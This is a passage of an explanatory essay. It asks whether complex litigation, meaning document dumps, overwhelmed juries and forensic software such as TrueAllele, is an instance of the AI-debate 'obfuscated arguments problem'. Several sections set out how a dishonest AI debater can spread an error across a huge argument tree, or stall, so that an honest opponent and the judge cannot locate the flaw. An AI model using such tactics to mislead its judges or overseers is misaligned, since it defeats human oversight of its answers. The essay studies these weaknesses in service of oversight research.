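# Is Complexity in Litigation an Instance of the Obfuscated Arguments Problem?

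## What is the obfuscated arguments problem?

The obfuscated arguments problem is a weakness of AI debate, a method of training and overseeing AI systems. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. The problem arises when one side gives a long argument for a conclusion that both sides know is wrong, but neither can say which step fails. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described the problem after more than a year of experiments in which people played the AI systems.

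Lawsuits have a similar structure. Two opposing sides argue before a judge or jury that usually knows less about the matter than they do, and the record may contain more documents and technical testimony than anyone in the room can read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, thought the comparison useful and wanted to know when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails to. Ordinary courtroom confusion can look much like the obfuscated arguments problem and still lack one of its parts, so whether litigation is evidence about the problem depends on exactly how the problem is defined.

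### How AI debate should work

People train AI systems partly by rating what the systems produce. A rater who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gives a poor signal, and this becomes more likely as the systems come to know more than the rater. Irving and colleagues proposed having a second system find the faults. Both systems see a question, and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge picks a winner. One system's gain is the other's loss. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), this method is attractive because the judge only has to choose between competing solutions, not solve the problem.

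The 2018 paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The full case for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path down it. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best reply at every turn, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

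Recursive debate turns this into a procedure. One debater splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, the debaters pick one to pursue, and they repeat the process until they reach something the judge can check directly. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work in 2019, gives a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It has to defend the total by dividing it, say into five primes up to 10 and four above. The four are right (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater challenges the five. The dishonest debater then divides the five into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, and the honest debater challenges the two. The judge could not have counted primes over a large range, but can check the numbers from 6 to 10 and find that only 7 is prime. Each round halves the range, so twenty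 rounds would be enough for a range of a million.

The same procedure can work on less tidy material. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a large piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one step in that function, then to how a library called by that step behaves. The human judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

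The honest debater wins such exchanges because it can point at the flaw. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong, and the honest debater steers the debate towards that part at each step. Irving and colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They also proved that, in an idealised version where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

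Debate also assumes that neither debater knows much more than the other. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, as they train systems for Go, so that each faces an opponent of about its own strength. Barnes and colleagues even treat the debaters as copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. A liar then cannot exploit its opponent's ignorance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, describes how Robert Moses drafted New York statutes in which a few phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the statutes did not notice. In a debate, Moses would face an opponent who also knew which phrases mattered and could point them out.

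If the liar does not know where the error in its own argument is, an honest debater with the same knowledge won't know either. The 2018 theorem does not cover this case because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always search the argument and find the error.

### The experiments with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues used people as debaters because AI systems could not yet argue well enough. They reasoned that if a set of rules fails to make human experts give laypeople helpful answers, it will probably fail with superhuman systems too. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other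 defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

Early debates in free text missed that target, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers imposed a fixed recursive format. Dishonest debaters then let key words change meaning between rounds, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later rounds. These changes helped with evasion and ambiguity but not with arguments too big for either debater to understand. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not exhibit a flaw in it, so a debater could use a large argument with a small error as long as nobody found the error.

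Barnes ran into a case of this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, friction aside, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure sends water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly confident that the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but she could not identify the mistake. The team called this the "long computation problem".

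In August 2020 the researchers posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* to recruit people who would try to break the rules. They offered $30 an hour to those willing to train as honest debaters. They also changed how they selected judges. Workers recruited online through Positly had judged poorly, partly through inattention. The team now admitted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which left attentive laypeople who still found the physics hard.

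With the better rules and judges, Barnes and Christiano found a dishonest strategy that they could not block. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a tree of reasonable-sounding subclaims that led to the wrong answer for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each question in a tree splits into subquestions, and the dishonest answers to those are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. Somewhere in each tree, an answer either does not follow from the ones below it or is plainly worse than the honest alternative. But at the early branch points it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it without checking every node.

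The post gives good evidence that such arguments exist in ordinary language, on questions with settled answers, but weaker evidence about how common they are or how well they hold up to scrutiny. It does not report how often judges fell for them. When a reader asked whether the team had checked if other experts could find the flaw from the transcripts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically, so a physicist new to the argument might have spotted the mistake in fifteen minutes. But she added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if machine learning models could be.

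### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano offer an artificial example that isolates the mechanism. RSA-2048 is a number of 617 decimal digits, the product of two large primes, and the debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The example works because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a number like this one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the security of RSA encryption rests on that difficulty.

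The honest debater reports that a primality test has found the number composite and gives a proof that the test is always right when it does so. The dishonest debater picks some number X, chosen so that neither side has any idea whether a factor is more likely to lie below it or above it, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

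If both claims are true, the number has no such factors. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one claim is false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Better preparation would not help, because a debater who could reliably pick the half containing the factor could keep halving the range until it found the factor. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about a thousand correct choices would factor RSA-2048.

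Suppose the dishonest debater continues the debate by splitting the range into a million intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find no error. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the primality proof that the honest debater makes about the intervals, saying that some step must be wrong but that it can't tell which. Every step the judge checks in the proof is correct, but so is almost every claim about the intervals.

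Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct, while failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that the number is prime. The judge could then reject all arguments of the factoring type. Barnes and Christiano were worried about arguments that the judge could not identify and reject in this way.

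### The construction from formal logic

A construction in formal logic does without the special mathematics. A debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a proposition A that, for all either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and it asserts:

(1) A.

(2) If A, then F.

Assertions (1) and (2) together imply F, so the inference is valid. Since F is false, exactly one of the assertions is false. If A is false, then (1) is false and (2) is true, because logicians count a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. If A is true, then (2) is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Even though the opponent knows that F is false, they have only an even chance of choosing the false assertion to attack.

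The debater now defends each assertion in the same way. For (1) it takes a new even-odds proposition B and asserts:

(1.1) If B, then A.

(1.2) If (1.1) is true, then A.

For (2) it takes another, C, and asserts:

(2.1) If C, then (2).

(2.2) If (2.1) is true, then (2).

Again, each pair implies the assertion above it. Checking every case shows that exactly one of the four new assertions is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

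| A | B or C | The false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| false | B true | 1.1 |
| false | B false | 1.2 |
| true | C true | 2.1 |
| true | C false | 2.2 |

Each further level doubles the number of final assertions, but still only one is false. Ten levels give one false assertion among 1,024.

A judge who checks 50 of those steps at random has about a 5% chance (50 in 1,024) of finding the flawed one. To have a 95% chance, the judge would need to check 973 steps, nearly the whole argument. A recursive debate does much worse than 50 random checks because it follows a single path. An honest debater who has to guess at each of the ten forks reaches the flawed step once in 1,024 debates on average.

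Fifty checks of an honest argument of the same size, in which all 1,024 steps are true, will find no errors. They will also find none in the dishonest argument 95 times out of 100. In either case, the judge has then seen fifty good steps and heard one debater vouch for the rest, while the other insists that one of them is bad but cannot say which. If the judge began by thinking the two kinds of argument equally likely, fifty clean checks should raise the estimated probability that the argument is honest from 50% to about 51%.

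Random checks would work better if the argument failed only when many steps were wrong. With 100 flawed steps among the 1,024, fifty random checks would find at least one more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail. They also thought that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

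For ordinary language they give a looser recipe. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and have enough substance that assuming it helps the debater's case. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which almost anything follows. The debater doesn't need to know which of its subclaims are false, or even whether its answer is false.

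### Why distrust of long arguments is no cure

An obvious response is to have the judge distrust long arguments in which everything depends on everything else. Two terms from computer science help explain the drawback of doing this. A debate protocol is complete if a right answer can win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version in which a debater who honestly defends a correct claim can win whatever the opponent does. A protocol is sound if a wrong answer cannot win, meaning that an honest opponent can beat any dishonest strategy with overwhelming probability.

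If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to locate a flaw, obfuscated arguments will get through and soundness is lost. Rejecting long conjunctive arguments stops them but sacrifices completeness, because some true conclusions have no short argument that a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest answers too. Two of them had around 30 nodes each with less than half the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A third honest tree, for another iceberg puzzle, had more than 20 nodes but only one finished branch.

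Honest arguments grow this long because experts often rely on knowledge that is hard to explain to laypeople. A physicist may see the answer at once using concepts that took years to acquire, and may trust those concepts from experience without having derived them from anything simpler. To persuade a layperson, the physicist has to justify the concepts or do without them, and either makes the argument much longer. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson could verify. A judge also cannot spot obfuscation by asking whether the argument is how the debater really came to its belief, because the answer is often no for honest debaters too.

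One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater should switch to arguing that its opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the natural next step but doubted that it would get far. An expert's grounds may be only a feeling, from having done many physics problems, that this approach will get messy, and there is no obvious way to break that feeling into steps for a judge. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument beforehand in language the judge can follow, so that the honest one can quote the unsupported sentence. Barnes accepted that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and recursive debate was meant to handle longer ones.

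Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate as a partial solution to the problem. One side splits a claim into subclaims, and the other only assigns them probabilities. The protocol rejects an argument if small errors in the subclaims could overturn its conclusion, even if the argument is true, because it still cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

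### The five conditions

Barnes and Christiano set out their case as a pair of lists, one describing the obfuscated arguments and the other describing the honest arguments that they could not tell apart from them. Taken together, the lists give five conditions that a dispute has to meet to be a genuine instance of the problem:

1. The conclusion is wrong, and both sides know that it is.
2. A few flawed steps are enough to sink the argument.
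3. The argument is too long for a random or exhaustive search to find them.
4. Neither side can locate the flaw.
5. True arguments of the same form exist, and the judge cannot tell them apart from the false one.

Condition 1 excludes honest disagreement, in which each side believes its own case. It also implies that the opponent's knowledge comes from outside the disputed argument. In the RSA-2048 example it came from the primality test, and in the two-pipes example it came from the impossibility of perpetual motion.

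Li and colleagues' example of a fragile argument illustrates condition 2. A debater claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and counts exactly 50 of them on its side. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the majority, so the opponent must check them all. But a diligent person could read 50 papers, so the example would not meet condition 3. Barnes's pipes example fails condition 3 more clearly. The Bernoulli argument has only a handful of steps, and she couldn't find the mistake because she didn't understand the physics well enough, but a better physicist could have found it.

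The RSA-2048 example clearly meets the first four conditions, but condition 5 is a problem because, as its inventors pointed out, a judge can learn to recognise an argument that amounts to factoring. Their post adds a proviso that belongs under the same condition. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to show a flaw if there were one. If the judge can rightly believe that, the opponent's failure to show one is evidence that the argument is good, and the judge can begin to tell true arguments from obfuscated ones.

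Condition 4 has a strict and a loose form. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict form, in which finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters, so no realistic amount of extra effort would help. The physics trees show only that the people who tried did not find the flaw, so they support the loose form but not the strict one. A contributor to the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that loose cases are common, because a debater often knows that more work would turn up a better answer. In most of these cases, the opponent can win if it gets more resources. Factoring is different because partial effort gives no partial knowledge of the factor. Another contributor pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over a great many steps, which is easy with primes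 but may be recognisably hard in most other subjects.

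## Is it the same problem when facts are buried in documents or a jury is overwhelmed?

A party with a weak case can benefit by handing over so many documents that the other side never finds the damaging one, or by presenting evidence so long and technical that the fact-finder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) loses track of it. Both tactics resemble the obfuscated arguments problem, but each lacks a different part of it.

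### Document dumps and the rules against them

In US civil cases, the parties exchange most of their documents during discovery, when each side can compel documents and sworn answers from the other. A party that must hand over a damaging document can put it among thousands of irrelevant ones and hope nobody reads it. Lawyers call this a document dump. Grewal (2014), in *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett*, called it "at best inefficient and at worst a tactic to work over the requesting party."

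Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34(b)(2)(E) restricts the practice. According to the text reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, a party must either produce documents "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form.

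Grewal, a federal magistrate judge in California, was hearing a dispute over who owned three patents on an air monitor and gas scrubber component. Two related companies, the Ventures, sent their opponent, James Barrett, about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email. The files came in folders with no index and nothing to show which employee, or even which company, had held them. Because the Ventures had not labelled anything, they had to prove that they kept their files that way in the ordinary course of business, and they offered no evidence of it.

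Grewal gave them 21 days to either label each document or supply information about its source, such as who had held it and what filing system it came from. They also had to provide load files, which hold searchable text and data about each document. But he refused to make them pay Barrett's legal fees, partly because Barrett had kept insisting on labels when the rule allows the alternative. The rule requires documents to be organized but doesn't limit how many there are, so a company that keeps a million relevant files in good order may hand over all of them in that order.

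A related rule covers interrogatories, the written questions that one side must answer for the other. Federal Rule 33(d), reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 33*, lets a party answer by pointing to its business records, but only if working out the answer from them would be about equally burdensome for both sides. The party must also identify the records in enough detail for the questioner to find them. The District of Columbia's local courts have a parallel provision, in DC Courts' *Rule 33. Interrogatories to Parties*. It requires that the questioner be able to find the records "as readily as the responding party could" and have a reasonable opportunity to examine and copy them.

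Without these limits, a party could answer a simple question by pointing to a mass of documents. In a federal suit against the cyclist Lance Armstrong and others, Armstrong answered some of the government's questions by referring to an attachment that listed more than 200 deposition transcripts and hundreds of other documents, according to a summary of *United States ex rel. Landis v. Tailwind Sports Corp*. The government objected, and Cooper (2016), in *Landis v. Tailwind Sports Corporation et al*, ordered Armstrong to supplement his answers to four questions within a week. It was the judge's second such order in six months.

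The penalty can be much heavier if a party keeps refusing. Robert Stooksbury, a minority investor in a Tennessee property company, sued Michael Ross and a group of Ross's associates and businesses for fraud and racketeering. Clay (2013) recounts the dispute in *Robert Stooksbury, Jr. v. Michael Ross*, which reached the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Stooksbury served his requests in August and September 2010. The defendants produced nearly 40,000 pages, which were mostly unresponsive to his requests and lacked Bates stamps, the running numbers lawyers use to refer to particular pages.

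After the defendants violated a court order of June 2011, a magistrate judge recommended deciding liability in Stooksbury's favour. In November, the trial judge chose the milder penalty of making them pay fees and costs, gave them ten more days to comply, and warned them what would happen if they didn't. Their next responses were no better. On January 30, 2012, less than a month before trial, the judge entered a default judgment, so the court accepted Stooksbury's factual allegations as true and the jury decided only the damages. These came to more than $36 million after the judge trebled part of them under the racketeering statute. Clay and the other appeals judges upheld the default judgment.

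*Stooksbury* is only partly an example of hiding facts in volume. The defendants had not supplied even basic tax returns, financial statements and bank records, so reading all 40,000 pages would not have turned them up. Stooksbury could name what was missing, and the judge could see that the defendants had not produced it, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot point to anything so specific.

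### One memo among a million documents

Suppose a manufacturer says it never knew about a defect in its brakes, but one memo among the million documents it has produced shows that it did. A reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour would need 20,000 hours to read them all, or about ten years of full-time work. On average, the reviewer would find the memo halfway through. A judge could then read and understand it in a few minutes.

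Sampling helps very little. Reading 1,000 documents at random takes 20 hours and gives a one in a thousand chance of finding the memo. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read 950,000 documents.

We can think of the manufacturer's case as a million small claims, each that a different document contains no sign the manufacturer knew of the defect. Together they imply that there is no such sign in any document, and all of them are true except the one about the memo. How well this fits the five conditions from the previous section depends on whether anyone at the company remembers the memo.

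| Condition | Somebody remembers the memo | Nobody remembers the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides know the conclusion is wrong | The company does; the plaintiff may only suspect it | Only if other evidence shows it |
| 2. A few flawed steps sink the argument | Yes, one document | Yes, one document |
| 3. Too long to search | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget |
| 4. Neither side can locate the flaw | No | Yes, until somebody searches |
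| 5. True arguments look the same | Yes, before a search | Yes, before a search |

A plaintiff who only suspects that a memo exists may be wrong. To meet condition 1, the plaintiff needs a reason to be sure, such as an invoice showing that the company paid an outside laboratory to investigate brake failures. The company's present managers may also see the invoice and realise that their predecessors must have known about the failures, even though none of the present managers knows where the paperwork is.

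As for condition 3, 20,000 hours is too much for one lawyer, but a hundred reviewers could do the work in five weeks. The productions that got the Ventures and the Ross defendants into trouble were far smaller. At 50 pages an hour, one person could read Barrett's 41,000 pages in 820 hours, or about five months. That would be a serious expense in an ordinary lawsuit, but the search is well within what a realistic effort could complete.

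### The case for treating it as the same problem

The case for calling buried facts an instance of the obfuscated arguments problem is strongest when the key fact is in a memo that nobody remembers. The plaintiff and the honest debater are each searching a huge set for one rare item that anyone could check once it was found. Factoring RSA-2048 has the same structure, because a factor is hard to find but can be confirmed with a single division.

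The judge's position is also similar. If the judge opens fifty of the manufacturer's documents at random, all fifty will almost certainly be harmless, just as they would be if the manufacturer were innocent. The plaintiff can say only that the memo must be somewhere in the documents. That confidence comes from outside the disputed material, as Barnes's did in the two-pipes debate.

The difference between a plaintiff who lacks a fact and an honest debater who can't locate an error is partly a matter of wording. The manufacturer claims that no document shows it knew, and the memo makes that claim false, so a plaintiff who finds the memo has also located the false claim.

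The comparison also holds when the limited resource is money. A wealthy defendant can afford to produce a million documents that a poor plaintiff can't afford to read. It makes little practical difference to that plaintiff whether finding the memo is impossible in principle or just costs more than the case is worth. If the obfuscated arguments problem is just that an honest party can know a claim is false and still be unable to show why within its budget, then a document dump is an instance of it.

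### Where the comparison fails

That broad version of the problem leaves out what made it so troubling for AI debate, which is that a dishonest debater never has to write out its whole argument. A document collection already exists in full, since somebody wrote or generated every item before the lawsuit. In the formal-logic construction, the debater states only two assertions per level, so sixty assertions over thirty levels imply a tree with about a billion final steps. Reading them all at 50 steps an hour would take more than 20 million hours, and somebody would first have to write them.

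Barnes and Christiano think an argument small enough to write out does not need an elaborate debate, because a model trained to imitate a human could check every step for flaws. They had hoped that debate could handle far larger arguments, but they now think that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these conclusions have a proof short enough for a debater to write down and for a fast judge, who may use random checks, to verify. The million documents are already few enough for a model to check without an elaborate debate.

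Extra resources therefore help much more with documents than with factoring a large number. Reading ten times as fast cuts the document search from 20,000 hours to 2,000. A similar speedup barely helps someone looking for a factor of RSA-2048 by trying possible factors one at a time. Even a computer a million times faster would help only as much as shortening the factor by about 20 of its 1,024 binary digits.

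The searcher can also use information about where the documents came from. If the million documents came from 200 employees, 5,000 from each, and the company identifies whose they were, the plaintiff can begin with those of the ten engineers who worked on brakes. That is 50,000 documents, or 1,000 hours of reading. Searchable text may reduce this further, because a memo about a brake defect probably contains the word "brake". This is why the source information and load files that Grewal ordered are useful. Somebody facing an obfuscated argument has no such clues about which branch to search first.

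Somebody on the hiding side also often knows where the damaging document is, or at least where documents of that kind would be. Rule 33(d) accounts for this difference in knowledge. EDRM's *When Can a Party Refer to Produced Records as an Answer to an Interrogatory?* discusses a 2025 case about the rule, *Red-D-Arc Inc. v. AMP 2 LLC*, and reports that if one party is substantially more familiar with the documents, the burden of finding the answer will generally not be equal, so that party can't simply refer the other side to them. A party relying on the rule also has to show that the documents contain the answer and specify which ones do for each question.

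This test would largely fail to catch an obfuscated argument. Suppose the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example says that the honest debater is free to examine any of its million intervals. Neither debater knows where the false claim is, so the burden of finding it is equal, and a rule meant to stop a knowledgeable party from exploiting an ignorant one gives little protection. The dishonest debater can also list every interval, so both can look up any of them with equal ease. It would struggle only to show that examining the intervals will reveal the answer.

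The objection about facts and errors still has some force. A damaging memo is usually recognisable when you read it, but a flawed step in an argument may not be. In Barnes and Christiano's honest trees, the debaters were only a few percentage points apart by the end, and a judge could examine such a step without knowing whom to believe. So the searcher may have to find the flawed step and then win an argument about it.

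Documents can present the same difficulty, though. An engineer who writes "we should revisit the tolerance question" may be admitting that the brakes fail, and a reviewer who reads 50 documents an hour may miss it. Hiding facts in volume comes closest to the obfuscated arguments problem when such a memo is vaguely worded, filed in an unexpected place and forgotten by everyone. Even this case meets condition 4 only in the loose form, because more time and better reviewers would probably find the memo.

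### When the jury cannot follow the argument

Now suppose there is nothing to search for. The manufacturer's expert uses a statistical analysis to argue that the company's brakes are no more dangerous than anyone else's. The plaintiff's expert immediately sees and points out that the analysis left out cars scrapped after a crash. The manufacturer's expert replies with a long account of sampling weights. The jurors can't tell who is right, so they go with the more confident witness.

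This fails condition 4 because the opponent has located the flaw. It is closer to the problem recursive debate was designed to solve, since the plaintiff's expert could steer the dispute towards a question that needs no expertise, such as whether the scrapped cars appear in a particular table.

But the judge's understanding still matters to the obfuscated arguments problem. In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader summarised the finding as showing that an expert can build a flawed argument that doesn't look suspect. Someone replied that the argument only has to avoid looking suspect to the judge.

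A judge's or jury's limited understanding can hurt an honest expert too. Suppose the expert says, correctly, "If my calculation were wrong, the other side's expert would have shown you where." A juror who doesn't know how hard such mistakes are to find can't tell how strongly the other expert's failure to show one supports the calculation. The honest argument may then lose because the jury can't tell it from an obfuscated one, even though nobody has made an obfuscated argument.

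Research on juries in complex cases provides evidence about this gap in understanding, but much less about obfuscated arguments. Kalven and Zeisel, and Eisenberg and others in a 2005 replication, compared juries' verdicts with those the judges would have reached. Heuer and Penrod (1994) studied complexity in real trials. Lloyd-Bostock (2007) interviewed jurors from the Jubilee Line fraud trial in England.

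How often a judge and jury agree doesn't show how often they are right. Suppose each reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases, with both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. But if a misleading argument fools both of them in every case, they will always agree and always be wrong. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because a judge and a jury can understand the evidence equally well and differ about how much proof a conviction needs.

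This limits what any agreement figure could show about obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument that misleads a jury should also mislead a judge, because every step that either of them checks looks fine. We would therefore expect high agreement whether both understood the case or the same hidden flaw fooled them both. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases where they knew the right answer independently of the trial. Barnes and Christiano had such answers in their experiments because they used physics puzzles.

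Interviews can reveal more about what jurors understood. If jurors can explain the case accurately afterwards, they are less likely to have simply given up on the evidence, while poor comprehension would be evidence that they were overwhelmed. But good comprehension wouldn't be evidence that the jury was safe from obfuscation, because an obfuscated argument doesn't depend on confusion. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with arguments in which a person can understand each step. A juror could follow every step of such an argument, describe them all correctly in an interview and still reach the wrong conclusion.

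### Stalling until the judge runs out of patience

A dishonest debater can overwhelm a judge with statements that are true and easy to understand, if it can make its opponent run out of time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate that includes this tactic. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every value and take turns revealing one at a time. The judge updates correctly on each value but has patience for only a fixed number. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that a debater would point out its opponent's lie and the judge could check any one feature.

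If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the honest debater can win by revealing all of them. If each has even one turn too few, such as ten turns for eleven relevant features, the outcome can be as wrong as the model allows.

Kovařík and Carey then add pairs of features that work like an objection and its answer. Each is very unlikely to apply, so at first the pair makes no difference to the judge's estimate of the probability that the honest debater is right. But in the world they consider, both apply. When the dishonest debater reveals the objection, the estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to reveal the answer to restore it. Each debater has then used a turn without teaching the judge anything about the original question.

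The exchange becomes lopsided if one objection takes several turns to answer. Suppose each side has 20 turns, and the honest debater needs ten of them to prove its case. The dishonest debater spends five turns raising five objections, each of which takes four turns to answer. If the honest debater answers them all, it uses all 20 turns and can't present its own evidence, so the judge is left with a first impression of the question. If it skips an answer, that objection stands and the honest debater loses.

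The judge can also be persuaded by whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey illustrate this with a judge who must decide whether the number of features with the value 1 is odd or even. The judge thinks such features are rare, so after each one the judge is sure there won't be another. Each new one reverses the answer, so the judge keeps switching sides with complete confidence. A jury that finds each expert convincing until the next one testifies would behave in much the same way.

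In all these examples the honest debater knows exactly what to say, because the model gives both debaters complete knowledge of the world. The model therefore describes an overwhelmed fact-finder but leaves out the central feature of the obfuscated arguments problem, which is that the honest debater does not know where the flaw is. More turns would let the honest debater in these examples finish, but in an obfuscated argument they would help only if there were enough to search a large part of the tree.

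Parties to a lawsuit can stall, and a document dump can be one way to do it. In *Stooksbury*, Clay counted nearly a year and a half of delay. The trial court had already postponed proceedings twice, and Stooksbury had to pay people to sort through the 40,000 pages while he still lacked the records he needed to prove liability. The default judgment kept the defendants from benefiting from the delay. The court could impose it without finding any hidden fact because the missed deadlines were obvious.

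AI debate has its own defences against stalling. In an early version of Barnes and Christiano's rules, the dishonest debater could keep returning the debate to the same question, so it might never reach anything the judge could assess. They then required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is, it chooses the next question; if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose; and if neither is, the debate ends. A debater who repeats a pointless question therefore loses some of its score each time, much as an order to pay the other side's fees makes obstruction more expensive in court.

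Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in a different order. If going last is a big advantage, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. AI developers could easily run the same debate twice with the order changed, but a court can't easily repeat a trial with the closing speeches reversed. The test would reveal a judge who always believes the last speaker. It would probably miss an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater can't name the flaw whether it speaks first or last.

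A judge can sometimes end a debate early without changing the verdict. Kovařík and Carey show this for debates in which each argument is independent evidence and each side presents its strongest arguments first. Suppose one side is eight units of evidence behind, its latest argument was worth one unit, and it has six turns left. It can add at most six more units, so it can't catch up, and the judge can stop. This would be a useful defence against a party that pads a weak case with minor points. It doesn't work for an obfuscated argument, where a single flawed step outweighs everything else, but the honest debater doesn't know which step it is and so can't present it first.

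The debaters could also argue about whether one of them is stalling. Kovařík and Carey consider adding a debate about fair play, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. In the brake case, a jury that couldn't follow the dispute about scrapped cars would then have to decide whether the long answer about sampling weights was an honest explanation or an attempt to stall.

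## Have courts met arguments whose flawed step could not be located?

The closest candidates are disputes over evidence produced by computer programs. Such a program resembles a very long argument in which the lines are the steps and the output is the conclusion, and one bad line can make the output wrong. Someone who distrusts the output usually can't say which line is at fault, and may not be allowed to read the code.

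### TrueAllele's 170,000 lines

One such dispute reached the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Two Jersey City police officers had seen two men fire handguns into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and another man a few blocks away, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis tied him to the mask. The samples from the guns were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked him to the revolver as well.

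Ordinary DNA analysis measures the lengths of DNA fragments at a fixed set of places in the genome. Each person has at most two lengths at each place, so a clean sample from one person is easy to compare with a suspect's. In a small sample from several people, the lengths overlap, some fail to appear, and contamination adds stray ones. The program TrueAllele models these effects statistically and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurements would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The ratio depends on assumptions built into the program, so nobody can check it by looking up the correct figure.

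At a hearing on whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for court, Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, opposed this. He said the code was dense and ran to about 170,000 lines, which would take a person reading ten lines an hour about eight and a half years. The company offered to let a defence expert view the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for breaking the terms. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer advising the defence, objected that he also needed to run the program.

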